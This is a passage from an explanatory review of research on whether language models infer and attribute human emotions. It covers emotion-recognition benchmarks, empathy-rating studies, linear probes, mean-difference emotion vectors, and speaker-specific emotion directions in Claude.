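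A better control is to test models on newly written questions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on FACET, a set of 480 items that experts wrote in Chinese and English. GPT-5 identified apparent emotions correctly 67% of the time in Chinese and 60% in English. For hidden emotions, which a character doesn't show openly, it scored 58% in Chinese and 32% in English. No model got more than about 38% of the hidden emotions right in English.

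These scores are far below 81%, but the new questions may be harder, so the gap doesn't show that earlier models had memorised the older tests. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance" as the colleague's emotion, but the official answer was "aversion/dissatisfaction". Lv and colleagues think the models tend to mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt, but many people might hesitate over that question too.

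EmoBench, another set of written scenarios, also has questions about why a person feels something. According to *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), some of its questions depend on a character's personal beliefs and experiences, or on how different people would react to the same event. Answering these questions is closer to what the inference condition requires.

However, the designers of all these tests choose the correct answers using theory or expert judgement. The STEU's answers come from appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a particular way of evaluating a situation. A model can therefore do well by knowing what people would normally feel, and still misjudge the feelings of a user whose reaction is unusual.

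Researchers can test whether a model gives conventional answers by comparing its answers with those of the people who had the feelings and those of observers. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* reports such a test, using a dataset of texts in which both the writer and other people had labeled the emotions. GPT-4 agreed more with the other people than with the writer, as we would expect from a model that had learned how situations look to an average observer.

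### What real people reported feeling

People find it hard to guess a stranger's feelings from text. In a dataset used for *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), human annotators chose the emotion the writer had reported only about half the time. Five small open models were right about 40% of the time or slightly more. A model's score that looks poor may therefore be close to human accuracy.

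*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) used videos of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini received only the transcripts. The 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, which also let them use tone of voice and facial expressions. The models judged both positive and negative emotions at least as accurately as the students did. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, had expected AI to be good at recognising feelings, and the result supports this.

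People who tell an emotional story often name their emotions. If the transcripts included words like "terrified", the models could have relied on those words instead of working out how the events would make someone feel.

Researchers can control for this by removing the emotion words. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which people described their own feelings in phrases like "I feel" followed by an emotion. They replaced the emotion with a blank and asked 14 models to fill it in. The hidden words covered 251 emotions, and GPT-4o chose the exact word 31.3% of the time.

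An exact match is a harsh standard, because a model that answers "grateful" gets no credit if the writer used "thankful". So Shu and colleagues also broke each word down into eight basic emotions plus positive and negative sentiment. In 38.8% of cases, GPT-4o's answer matched the writer's on all ten. The models generally did worse when asked to reason step by step before answering.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, had one of the best results, finding the exact word 31.8% of the time. It was trained to fill in blanks in human text and had no feedback tuning, so text prediction alone can evidently teach a model to do this task about as well as GPT-4o did. The comparison somewhat favours RoBERTa, because filling in blanks is what it was trained to do.

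Hiding only the writer's emotion word leaves other clues in the post. In one example, a person with no acting experience gets a film role and feels [blank]. The hidden word is "afraid", but "scared" appears later in the post. A stricter test would remove every emotion word, and perhaps phrases like "I can't stop crying".

Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts where GPT-4o's answer differed substantially from the writer's, and asked three experts on emotion which word fitted better. The experts didn't know which word was whose. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, though they often disagreed with one another. The writer is the best authority on the feeling but may not have picked the best word for it. The result also illustrates why observers' judgement is a lenient standard, since an answer can seem right to an expert even when it differs from what the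 writer reported.

All of this concerns single pieces of text, but a chatbot has to follow a user's feelings through a conversation. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven American adults held 200 conversations with various models. The participants marked points where their mood shifted or they felt something strongly, and labelled them from a list of 20 emotion words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then read the conversations one turn at a time and predicted these labels.

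Their scores were very low. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of participants' labels that a model identified with the share of its predictions that were right, and has a maximum of 1. Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. When the researchers gave partial credit for similar emotions, the best score was only 0.278. But participants could label as many or as few turns as they liked, so the models had to predict when somebody would record a feeling as well as what the feeling was, and a person reading the transcripts might not do much better.

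The participants also ranked three possible replies at each turn, one of which they had written themselves. Given two of the replies, Opus 4.7 correctly predicted which one the participant preferred 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the eleven models produced rankings that were slightly negatively correlated with the participants' own. Models that were better at recognising emotions were not consistently better at predicting which reply a person wanted. With only eleven participants, the study can't establish how well this holds for users in general, but it suggests that a model that is good at inferring what people feel won't necessarily be good at using that inference to choose a reply.

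### When people rate the replies

Raters often judge chatbots' answers to be more empathetic than doctors'. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy. In one, published by Ayers and colleagues in 2023, clinicians rated answers to 195 questions from an online forum and judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. In another, 64 patients rated the empathy of ChatGPT-4's answers at an average of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 2.70 for expert physicians' answers. One of the eight studies found no significant difference.

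Doctors who answer strangers' questions online may not be trying to sound empathetic. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. Their replies received an average empathy rating of 3.71, compared with 4.14 to 4.20 for three older models. But the models' replies tended to follow a template, which a rater who sees one reply at a time can easily miss.

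Raters may also be rewarding length. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an earlier review which warned that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic regardless of content. Researchers could control for this by asking people and models to write the same number of words. They could also test whether raters are rewarding general warmth by showing each reply under a different sad message. Suppose the reply "That must be so painful" was written for a post about a bereavement. If raters scored it just as highly under a post about a stolen bicycle, they would be responding to its tone rather than to how well it fitted the post.

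*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, describes nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-generated replies labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), participants found the replies more supportive and caring when they believed a person had written them. Length and warmth can't explain the difference because the wording was identical. Ratings of empathy therefore depend partly on what people believe about the writer, which is unrelated to whether the writer understood them.

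Some researchers use language models as raters instead. EQ-Bench 3, for example, puts models through difficult role-plays and uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to compare the results. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that model judges came close to the level of agreement among experts and were more reliable than crowd-workers. This makes model judges useful for scoring large numbers of replies. But close agreement about how empathetic a reply sounds doesn't show whether it fits what the user felt.

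Comparing how well the same models recognise feelings with how well they reply to them is more informative. In the study by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 was among the best at recognising emotions, but it ranked last of the nine models for its conversations in Chinese and eighth for those in English. Kimi K2 ranked first in English, although its recognition was slightly below average.

In one test scenario, a woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The model Doubao's reply pointed out this contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the woman's feelings and then listed possible solutions. Doubao's reply is better evidence that a model used the details of her situation, because the same reply would make no sense to most other people whose husbands had disappointed them. GPT-5 may have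 inferred her feelings equally well and also inferred that she wanted advice, so its low rating isn't evidence that its inference failed.

### Four short messages

A few matched messages can show more clearly than a long test whether a program infers feelings from the situation or relies on emotional words. Suppose one program links individual words to feelings, so that "negative" counts towards sadness and "asleep" towards tiredness, while another works out what the situation would mean to the writer. The two programs might respond to four messages as follows.

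| Message | Word-matcher | Inference from the situation |
|---|---|---|
| "We've been trying for a year. This morning's test was negative." | Sad | Disappointed |
| "We've been careful for a year. This morning's test was negative." | Sad | Relieved |
| "They found my son asleep in the neighbour's shed." | Tired | Relieved |
| "Customs waved us through without opening a single bag." | No clear answer | Relieved |

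The first two messages differ by one word, and neither "trying" nor "careful" names a feeling. To interpret both correctly, a program has to work out that the test is probably a pregnancy test and that the couples want opposite results. The last two messages share no words. One writer has recovered a missing child and the other has probably got undeclared cheese through an airport, but both are likely to be relieved.

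Researchers should score such messages in pairs. A program that always gives the same answer to the first two messages would get half of them right, which might seem acceptable in an overall average, but would never get both right. A program that chose randomly between "disappointed" and "relieved" would get both right a quarter of the time. The pairs also need to be new, and researchers should check with human readers that the intended feelings are the obvious ones.

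Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how the model achieved it. People trying to conceive often write about negative tests, so a better word-matcher could link the combination of "trying" and "negative" to disappointment. Researchers could test for this by adding, "I haven't told him that I changed my mind in March." The writer is now probably relieved, and perhaps guilty. But a more elaborate set of associations might cover that case too.

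If a model kept succeeding as the additions became stranger, we could reasonably conclude that it met the inference condition. We still couldn't tell from its answers whether it had one general representation of relief or many narrow ones that happened to lead to the same word.

A model may identify someone's feelings when asked but not consider them unprompted. A test question about the writer's feelings prompts the model to work them out. But someone who tells a chatbot about a negative pregnancy test might only ask how soon to take another. A model that would have answered "disappointed" if asked how the person felt could reply with only the number of days.

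## Reading emotion from a model's activations

A chatbot may detect that a user is disappointed even if it answers only the question it was asked. Researchers can look for signs of this in its activations without asking it about feelings. They mostly either train a classifier to predict an emotion from the activations, or average the activations for texts about that emotion and subtract the average for other texts.

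### Training a probe at each layer

To train a classifier, researchers need texts that people have labelled by emotion, such as descriptions of situations labelled "afraid" or "grateful". They run each text through the model and save its activations at every layer. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, so researchers either average the lists across tokens or keep only the last token's, which may contain information that attention has copied from the rest of the text.

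They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, on most of the texts. A common choice is logistic regression. Given a list of activations *h*, it assigns emotion *e* the probability

*P*(*e* | *h*) = exp(*w*<sub>*e*</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>*e*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*w*<sub>*k*</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>*e*</sub> contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *b*<sub>*e*</sub> is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the emotions. Training adjusts the weights and constants but leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then count how often the probe picks the right label for texts it was not trained on. They train a separate probe for each layer because emotion may be easier to read at some layers than at others.

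### Subtracting averages

The other method produces a direction in the activations for each emotion:

*v*<sub>*e*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*e*</sub> − *μ*

where *μ*<sub>*e*</sub> is the average activation for texts about emotion *e* and *μ* is the average for texts about all the emotions. Researchers can then measure how closely the activations for a new text match that direction, often with cosine similarity:

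cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The bars stand for the length of each vector, so the result depends only on direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

The subtraction is necessary because activations for different texts have so much in common. In the Llama model that Bollepally and colleagues studied, the averages for different emotions had cosine similarities above 0.99 before subtraction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (20, 1) for "afraid" and (20, −1) for "grateful". Their cosine similarity would be 0.995. The average of the two is (20, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

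The result also depends on which average researchers subtract. If neutral texts averaged (18, 0), subtracting that average would leave (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Both vectors would still contain whatever distinguishes emotional texts from neutral ones.

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) derived vectors for 20 emotions from small open models by subtracting a neutral average. Anthropic's researchers instead subtract the average over all emotions. Their vectors therefore add up to zero, so each must have a negative cosine similarity with at least one other, whatever the size of the model. Jeong found no negative cosine similarity between any pair of opposite emotions, with a lowest value of 0.322 for "happy" and "sad", and concluded that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models. Because the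 two methods subtract different averages, Jeong's positive values don't show that small models arrange emotions differently from Claude.

### The map of emotions

To find emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, just over 205,000 in total. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Because the topics were the same for every emotion, this subtraction removes much of what is specific to a topic.

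They also tried to remove patterns unrelated to emotion. They ran neutral transcripts through the model and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most. They then removed the top directions, which together accounted for half the variation, from the emotion vectors. This reduced the noise from one token to the next, though their main findings held without this step.

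When the researchers applied the same analysis to the 171 emotion vectors, the main axis accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second axis accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For 45 of the emotions, the researchers could compare positions on these axes with ratings from an earlier study of people. Positions on the main axis correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rated the emotions (valence), and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with how intense people rated them (arousal).

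These correlations don't show that the model infers anyone's feelings, because the researchers expect that simple word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, might have a similar structure.

Other studies also find an axis for pleasantness but agree less about the other axes. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) interpreted the second axis in Llama-3.1-8B as a sense of control and the third as the urge to approach or avoid something, with intensity only fourth. They named the axes from how a small set of emotions lined up along each, and the arrangement of fear, sadness and happiness could fit several psychological descriptions.

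Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested the resemblance more formally. They trained a probe to distinguish each pair of emotions in a set of Reddit comments and used its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions that are hard to tell apart lie close together. For each layer, they turned these distances into a two-dimensional map, then rotated and scaled it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal. To see how closely the maps would fit by chance, they repeated the fitting 2,000 times with the emotion labels shuffled.

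The real maps fitted significantly better in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral-7B's 32 and 34 of Llama-3-70B's 80. At the 5% threshold, about two of Gemma's layers would pass by chance. The probes were trained only on comments that the model had already classified correctly, 19.4% of the comments for Gemma and 13.7% for Mistral, so the maps may not apply to comments that the models misclassified.

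Choi and Weber looked separately at cases where a model named the wrong emotion, and found that its activations tended to lie between the right emotion and the one it had named. A classifier based on this pattern could tell whether Gemma's answers were right or wrong with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for always predicting that the answer was wrong. A chatbot could use such a signal to notice when it may have misread a user and ask what they meant.

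### Changing a single number

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the emotion vectors on twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, and the readings generally matched the intended emotions. But the message meant to suggest guilt includes "I feel terrible", and the one meant to suggest anger includes "I want to scream", so the model might have relied on those phrases.

Message templates in which only a quantity changes are a stricter test. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the dose in milligrams ranges from safe to dangerous. The emotion readings, taken just before the model's reply, varied with how dangerous the dose was.

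The number alone can't explain this, because 8,000 is life-threatening as a dose of Tylenol in milligrams but harmless as a count of steps. To respond to the danger, a model has to combine the number with the drug and the unit, which counting emotional words would not do. In a related message, from a user who feels great after an overdose, the difference between a safe and a dangerous dose became clear only in the later layers.

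A model might still associate larger numbers with stronger feelings regardless of what they count. Researchers could check this with templates in which a larger number is good news, such as years since a patient's last seizure. The readings may also reflect the alarm the model is about to express in its reply. A man who has misread the label may feel calm, so a high reading for fear would fit his situation but not his feelings.

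Two further comparisons suggest that later layers do more than register emotional words. When a user said they did *not* feel an emotion, the early layers responded to the emotion word almost as if they did, but the reading dropped to nearly zero by the late layers. In the other comparison, a user said their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described plans for an anniversary party in identical words. The happiness reading in the late layers still differed between the two versions through the party description, while the reading in the early layers hardly did.

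### How far a probe beats word counts

Bollepally and colleagues ran one of the few studies that compare a probe with a program that only counts words. They used 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions, training probes on 80% of the descriptions and testing them on the remaining 800. The best layer for Llama-3.2-3B was layer 11, about two-fifths of the way through the model.

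| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest average activation at layer 11 | 52.1% |
| Probe on the initial token lookup | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe classified about 509 descriptions correctly, compared with 437 for the word counts. The difference of 72 is unlikely to be luck, but it is small compared with the 357 by which word counting beat guessing. The words people used can therefore explain most of the probe's success.

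Bollepally and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in a description. At the initial lookup, before any information has passed between tokens, this average is little more than a word count, so it makes sense that the two scores are nearly identical. The layers up to layer 11 added about nine percentage points. Assigning each description to the emotion with the nearest average activation, which is close to the mean-difference method, did slightly worse than counting words.

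The probe's lead over word counts also varied between emotions. In telling "devastated" from "sad", the probe scored 75.5% and word counts 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. In telling "afraid" from "terrified", the probe scored 60.3%, slightly below the 61.4% for word counts.

Part of the probe's lead over word counts may come from recognising topics better, which doesn't require any representation of how the writer feels. One description labelled "devastated" reads, in full, "Passing of my mother." It contains no emotion word, but if people who choose that label often write about deaths, a probe could get it right by detecting bereavement. A word-counting program has to learn separately that "passing", "died" and "funeral" go with the label, while a language model has already learned from pretraining that these words are related.

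Researchers could separate topic from feeling by leaving passages about death out of the probe's training data and then testing the probe on them. The test should include some that express an unusual feeling about a death, such as "The funeral was at ten, and by noon we had stopped pretending to miss him." A probe that had learned only to recognize topics should fail on these.

Reichman and colleagues used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so the content stayed roughly the same while the emotion changed. They compared the resulting directions with those from eight collections of human writing, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English. This makes it unlikely that the directions represent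 only the topics of one collection, though the rewriting may have added emotional words.

However, when the researchers trained probes on activations reduced to these directions, the probes classified only 39% to 47% of the human texts correctly. This doesn't contradict the high similarities, because averages can match closely even when individual texts vary widely.

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) provide more direct evidence about the role of emotional words in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*. They probed Llama-3.1-8B for six emotions in crowdsourced descriptions of events, and repeated this with a "hidden" version of the texts, apparently with the emotion words masked. When the prompt asked for the emotion, accuracy at the last layer was 81% for the ordinary texts and 70% for the hidden ones. The model evidently has other clues to the emotion, although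 the topic could be one of them.

### Where emotion is readable, and when

Across the studies, emotion generally becomes readable well before the final layer. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes on about 400,000 comments in seven categories (six emotions plus neutral). Accuracy peaked at 77.6% halfway through Llama-3.2-3B and at 79.8% three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. At the initial lookup, accuracy for both models was at chance, about 14%, because the probes read only the last token, which has no information about the rest of the text at that point. This baseline is therefore much weaker than Bollepally's, which counted the words in the whole description.

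The labels also limit what these high scores mean, because the probes' accuracy measures agreement with another language model, not with what any writer felt. That larger model, Qwen3-32B, classified the comments, rewrote many of the neutral ones to add emotion and generated others from scratch. Some of the labels are wrong. For example, the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" is labelled "sadness".

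Jeong found that emotion vectors were most distinct halfway through SmolLM2, a small language model. Their average cosine similarity was 0.357 there, compared with 0.960 a quarter of the way through and 0.930 at the end. A likely explanation is that early layers mostly represent individual words, while the last layers are mainly involved in selecting the next token.

Maheswaran and Desarkar show that the prompt also affects how accurately emotion can be read. They read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of each prompt, which the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. For a set of tweets, accuracy at the final layer was 54% when the prompt gave no instruction and 79% when it asked for the emotion. Without the instruction, the model may still have held the information elsewhere, but its next output depended less on having it at the last token.

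This makes it hard to apply results from classification tasks to ordinary conversation, where users rarely ask a chatbot to name their emotion. The effect also depends on wording. A longer instruction with the same purpose produced only 56%, hardly better than no instruction.

A model may answer questions about emotion poorly even when a probe can read emotion from its activations. On EmoBench's six-option questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly only 26.5% of the time when answering directly and 42.5% when reasoning step by step. These questions are harder than labelling tweets, so the low scores don't prove that the model failed to use information it had. That failure is possible, though, because a probe can read emotion from one layer even if no later layer uses it.

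### Base models and tuned models

The evidence suggests that most of the emotional information readable from a chatbot's activations is already readable after pretraining, so training on human feedback is probably not its main source.

Zhang and Zhong probed the base and tuned versions of seven models. They concluded that tuning sharpens the representation of emotion, but their figures support this only partly. When both versions received the bare text, the tuned Qwen models scored 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points higher than the base models, while the tuned Llama models scored 1.8 to 4.1 points lower. With chat formatting added, every tuned model scored higher than its base version, by less than five points, but the base models did not receive that formatting.

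Reichman and colleagues also found that tuning had mixed effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered probe accuracy from 47% to 40% on English texts but raised it from 40% to 45% on texts in other languages. The tuned version's emotion directions matched more closely across collections, with an average similarity on English texts of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the base version.

Tuning may affect how a model writes about emotion more than how it reads about it. Jeong compared emotion vectors taken from model-written stories with vectors taken from prepared passages. With the stories, tuning made the emotions more distinct in Llama-3.2-3B. The average similarity between different emotions was 0.441 in the tuned version and 0.633 in the base version. With the prepared passages, the difference was much smaller (0.596 tuned, 0.668 base). In Mistral-7B, the two versions barely differed with either kind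 of text. Jeong used only three passages and ten stories per emotion, so small differences are not reliable.

### Reading the reasons for a feeling

A probe that labels the birthday message "sad" doesn't show whether the model represents the reason for the sadness. Appraisal theory, which links emotions to how people evaluate events, suggests also looking for whether the person expected the event, could control it or blames somebody for it. For example, a loss tends to cause sadness if nobody could have prevented it, but anger if it resulted from someone's carelessness.

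*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* reports evidence that models represent appraisals as well as emotions. The researchers found that emotion representations were concentrated in particular regions of the models, across several families and sizes. When they altered the representations of appraisal concepts, the models' generated text changed as appraisal theory would predict. This is better evidence of a link between appraisals and emotions than probes alone, since a model might represent who was to blame for an event without connecting that to anyone's feelings.

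Appraisal readings would also make the test of inference harder. "The storm took our roof" and "The builder forgot our roof" would both upset the owner, so a probe for unpleasant feelings should respond to both. A probe for blame should respond mainly to the message about the builder. If it also did so for unfamiliar events, the model would be representing part of the reason for the feeling. The model would still need to track the owner's view, because an owner who had told the builder to take the week off might not blame the builder.

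### Checking the probe

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training on labelled examples rather than from the model. Activations contain thousands of numbers, and a flexible enough classifier can find combinations that predict a label even if the model doesn't use them. This is a particular concern with Zhang and Zhong's probes, which have two layers and can learn more complicated rules than logistic regression.

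John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which Bollepally and colleagues cite. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and use the same label wherever the word appears. They train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 90% on the real task and 85% on the control would have a selectivity of only five points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the model.

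Shuffling the emotion labels, as Bollepally and colleagues did, is a weaker check. A shuffled label has no connection to the text, so no probe could predict it for a new description, however much it had memorised. The score of 10.6% shows that the test was not leaking answers, but not how much the probe could learn on its own. A closer equivalent of a control task would assign common nouns to random groups, so that every description mentioning a dog was in group 3 and every one mentioning an exam was in group 7. If the probe learned these groups as easily as the emotions, it might be learning the emotions from nouns too.

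Testing a probe on a different kind of text can also show what the probe itself contributes to its readings. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which the speaker might express the emotion, hide it or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, including 76% for hidden emotions, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings contained little discernible emotion. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. In the same test, their main emotion vectors responded most strongly to passages that illustrated the right emotion.

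Surface features other than words, such as length, can also mislead a probe. Reichman and colleagues report that 98% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama-3.1-8B could distinguish sadness from other emotions, and take this as a sign that emotional information is spread widely through the model. They recorded each neuron's highest value in each text, which tends to be higher in longer texts. If the sad texts were longer, as they were in Zhang and Zhong's collection, length could explain some of the result.

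Researchers can correct for a surface feature by residualising, which means subtracting the part of a reading that the feature predicts. They first give each text a surface score *s*, such as its length or a word-counting program's estimate of how sad it is. They then fit a straight line that predicts the probe's reading *r* from *s*, and keep what is left over:

*r*<sub>residual</sub> = *r* − (*a* + *bs*)

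where *a* and *b* are the constants that define the line.

For example, a word-counting program might give both messages about a negative pregnancy test a sadness score of 0.6, from which the fitted line predicts a reading of 0.3. If the actual readings are 0.5 for the couple who had been trying for a year and 0.1 for the couple who had been careful, the residuals are +0.2 and −0.2, a difference that the word-counting score can't explain.

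The correction depends on how well the surface score captures the wording. A program that counts single words would miss the combination of "trying" and "negative", so a probe that relied on that combination would still seem to have inferred something. Residualising can also remove too much, because sad people often use sad words. If nothing remained after the correction, the model might still represent the writer's sadness, but researchers could not use these texts to distinguish that from a response to the wording.

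## Whether the model keeps the user's feelings apart from others'

A probe can show that fear is active in a model without showing whose fear it is. Suppose a user writes, "My brother is going white-water rafting tomorrow and he's terrified. I keep telling him it's perfectly safe." If the "afraid" vector becomes active, it may represent the brother's fear, a fear the user is hiding behind the reassurance, the concern the Assistant is about to express, or the model's estimate of how dangerous rafting is.

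The right reply depends on whether the user is calm or frightened. A calm user probably wants help with a nervous brother, while a frightened one may want reassurance for themselves that rafting is safe. To meet the attribution condition, a model has to distinguish these possibilities.

### A happy user and a dangerous dose

In Sofroniew and colleagues' overdose message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user feels "really great", has no pain left and wants help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was a safe 1,000. The difference appeared on the user's own words and was largest just before the reply.

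But this user is delighted, not terrified. The researchers conclude that the reading on the user's words reflects the model's assessment of the situation rather than the feeling the user expressed. That seems right, and it means we can't assume an emotion belongs to the user just because it is active while the model processes the user's message.

A model has to represent a false belief to attribute the right feeling here. The user is happy because they don't know the dose is dangerous, much as Maxi looks in the wrong cupboard because he doesn't know the chocolate was moved. A model that understood this would represent both the user's happiness and the danger. The researchers report only the "terrified" readings for this message, so we can't tell whether "happy" stayed active too.

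A further comparison could separate the danger from the user's fear. Suppose the user writes, "I took 8,000 mg an hour ago and I've only just read the label." The danger is the same, but the user is now probably frightened. If the "terrified" reading were no higher than before, it would probably reflect only the danger.

### The end of the message and the start of the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the emotion vectors distinguish the user's feeling from the tone of the coming reply. They used the eight messages in which the two should differ, such as one from a user who is nervous about AI. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before the reply.

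The researchers then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the emotion vectors on those tokens. These measurements correlated at 0.87 with those taken just before the reply and at 0.59 with those taken at the end of the user's message. So the emotional tone of the reply is largely set before the model writes the first word, and it is not simply copied from the user's message.

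The 0.11 correlation is low partly because the researchers chose messages where the user's feeling and the reply's tone should differ. When a user is delighted by a daughter's first steps, the Assistant usually sounds delighted too, so the same readings could represent either one's feeling. The three correlations also fit together oddly. If they all came from the same set of readings, the readings at the two earlier points would together have to predict the reply's readings almost perfectly. The researchers may have used different sets of emotions for different comparisons, in which case the 0.11 and the 0.59 aren't directly comparable.

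A transcript in the same paper shows the separation more clearly. A user writes with frantic excitement about talking to an AI, and the Assistant answers warmly. The "happy" vector is active for both, but the "calm" vector is active only for the Assistant.

However, a model could produce this pattern by tracking who is speaking. That would not be enough for the rafting message, where the user mentions someone else's feeling.

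### Two people in one sentence

To test messages of that kind, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. An example of the same form would be, "My sister is furious and my brother is relieved. I'm seeing her tonight and him on Sunday."

When the model reached the second mention of a person, activation of the vector for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. In the example, "her" would activate the vector for the sister's anger but not the one for the brother's relief. The pronoun itself contains no emotion, so the model must have connected it to the right person and retrieved her emotion from the earlier sentence.

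This is the most direct evidence that Claude can attribute feelings to particular people. But the text states those feelings outright, so the evidence doesn't show that Claude can infer them. A harder test would replace "My sister is furious" with "My sister has cut me out of the wedding photos."

The model can't store the anger at the word "sister", because attention only looks backwards and "furious" comes later. It has to store the pairing at "furious" or after it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for a similar problem, in which a model has to track what each character in a story believes about an object:

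1. The model gives each character, object and state a marker for its order of appearance, such as "first character" or "second character".
2. It copies the markers for the character and the object to the place where it stores the marker for the state, which links the three together.
3. When a question mentions a character and an object, the model uses their markers to find the linked state marker.
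4. It then uses the state marker to find the word itself and gives that word as the answer.

A model could retrieve feelings the same way, with "furious" in place of the state. The paper is about beliefs, though, and nobody seems to have checked whether Claude retrieves the sister's anger by these steps.

### Directions for the speaker and the listener

In a conversation, a model has to represent the feelings of at least two people. To see how Claude does this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a language model write dialogues between a person and an AI. They chose an emotion at random for each speaker, and the dialogue had to convey both without naming them. They then derived separate directions for the user's emotion and the Assistant's emotion during each speaker's turns.

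If the model had a fixed direction for the user's fear, it should be the same during both speakers' turns. Instead, the directions depended on who was speaking:

| | During the user's turns | During the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **The user's emotion** | Present-speaker direction | Other-speaker direction |
| **The Assistant's emotion** | Other-speaker direction | Present-speaker direction |

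For each emotion, the present-speaker direction was very similar whoever was speaking, and so was the other-speaker direction. But the two directions were nearly at right angles to each other (their cosine similarity was close to 0). They work rather like the words "my" and "your", in that "my fear" refers to the user's fear when the user is speaking and to the Assistant's when the Assistant is.

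In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost orthogonal, so this result alone is weak evidence. The matches across turns are stronger evidence because they would be very unlikely by chance. The two sets of directions also arrange the emotions in much the same way. For example, we would expect fear to be close to panic and far from joy in both sets.

The scheme is not specific to chatbots. The researchers found nearly the same directions when they replaced the user and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when the Assistant told the dialogue as a story. We would expect this if the model learned the scheme in pretraining, where it saw many pairs of speakers and nothing trained it to treat either speaker as itself.

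The researchers found no direction in Claude that means "the user is afraid" at every point in a conversation. But a chatbot usually talks to one person, so a direction for "the other speaker is afraid" identifies the user well enough during the reply. In a group chat where Priya is frightened and Tom is bored, a direction for "the other speaker" wouldn't distinguish between them, so the model would also need something like the markers for individual characters.

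The other-speaker directions also seem to include a likely reaction to the other person's feeling. The researchers compared them with the present-speaker directions for all the emotions, and found these among the closest matches:

| When the other speaker is | The closest present-speaker emotions include |
|---|---|
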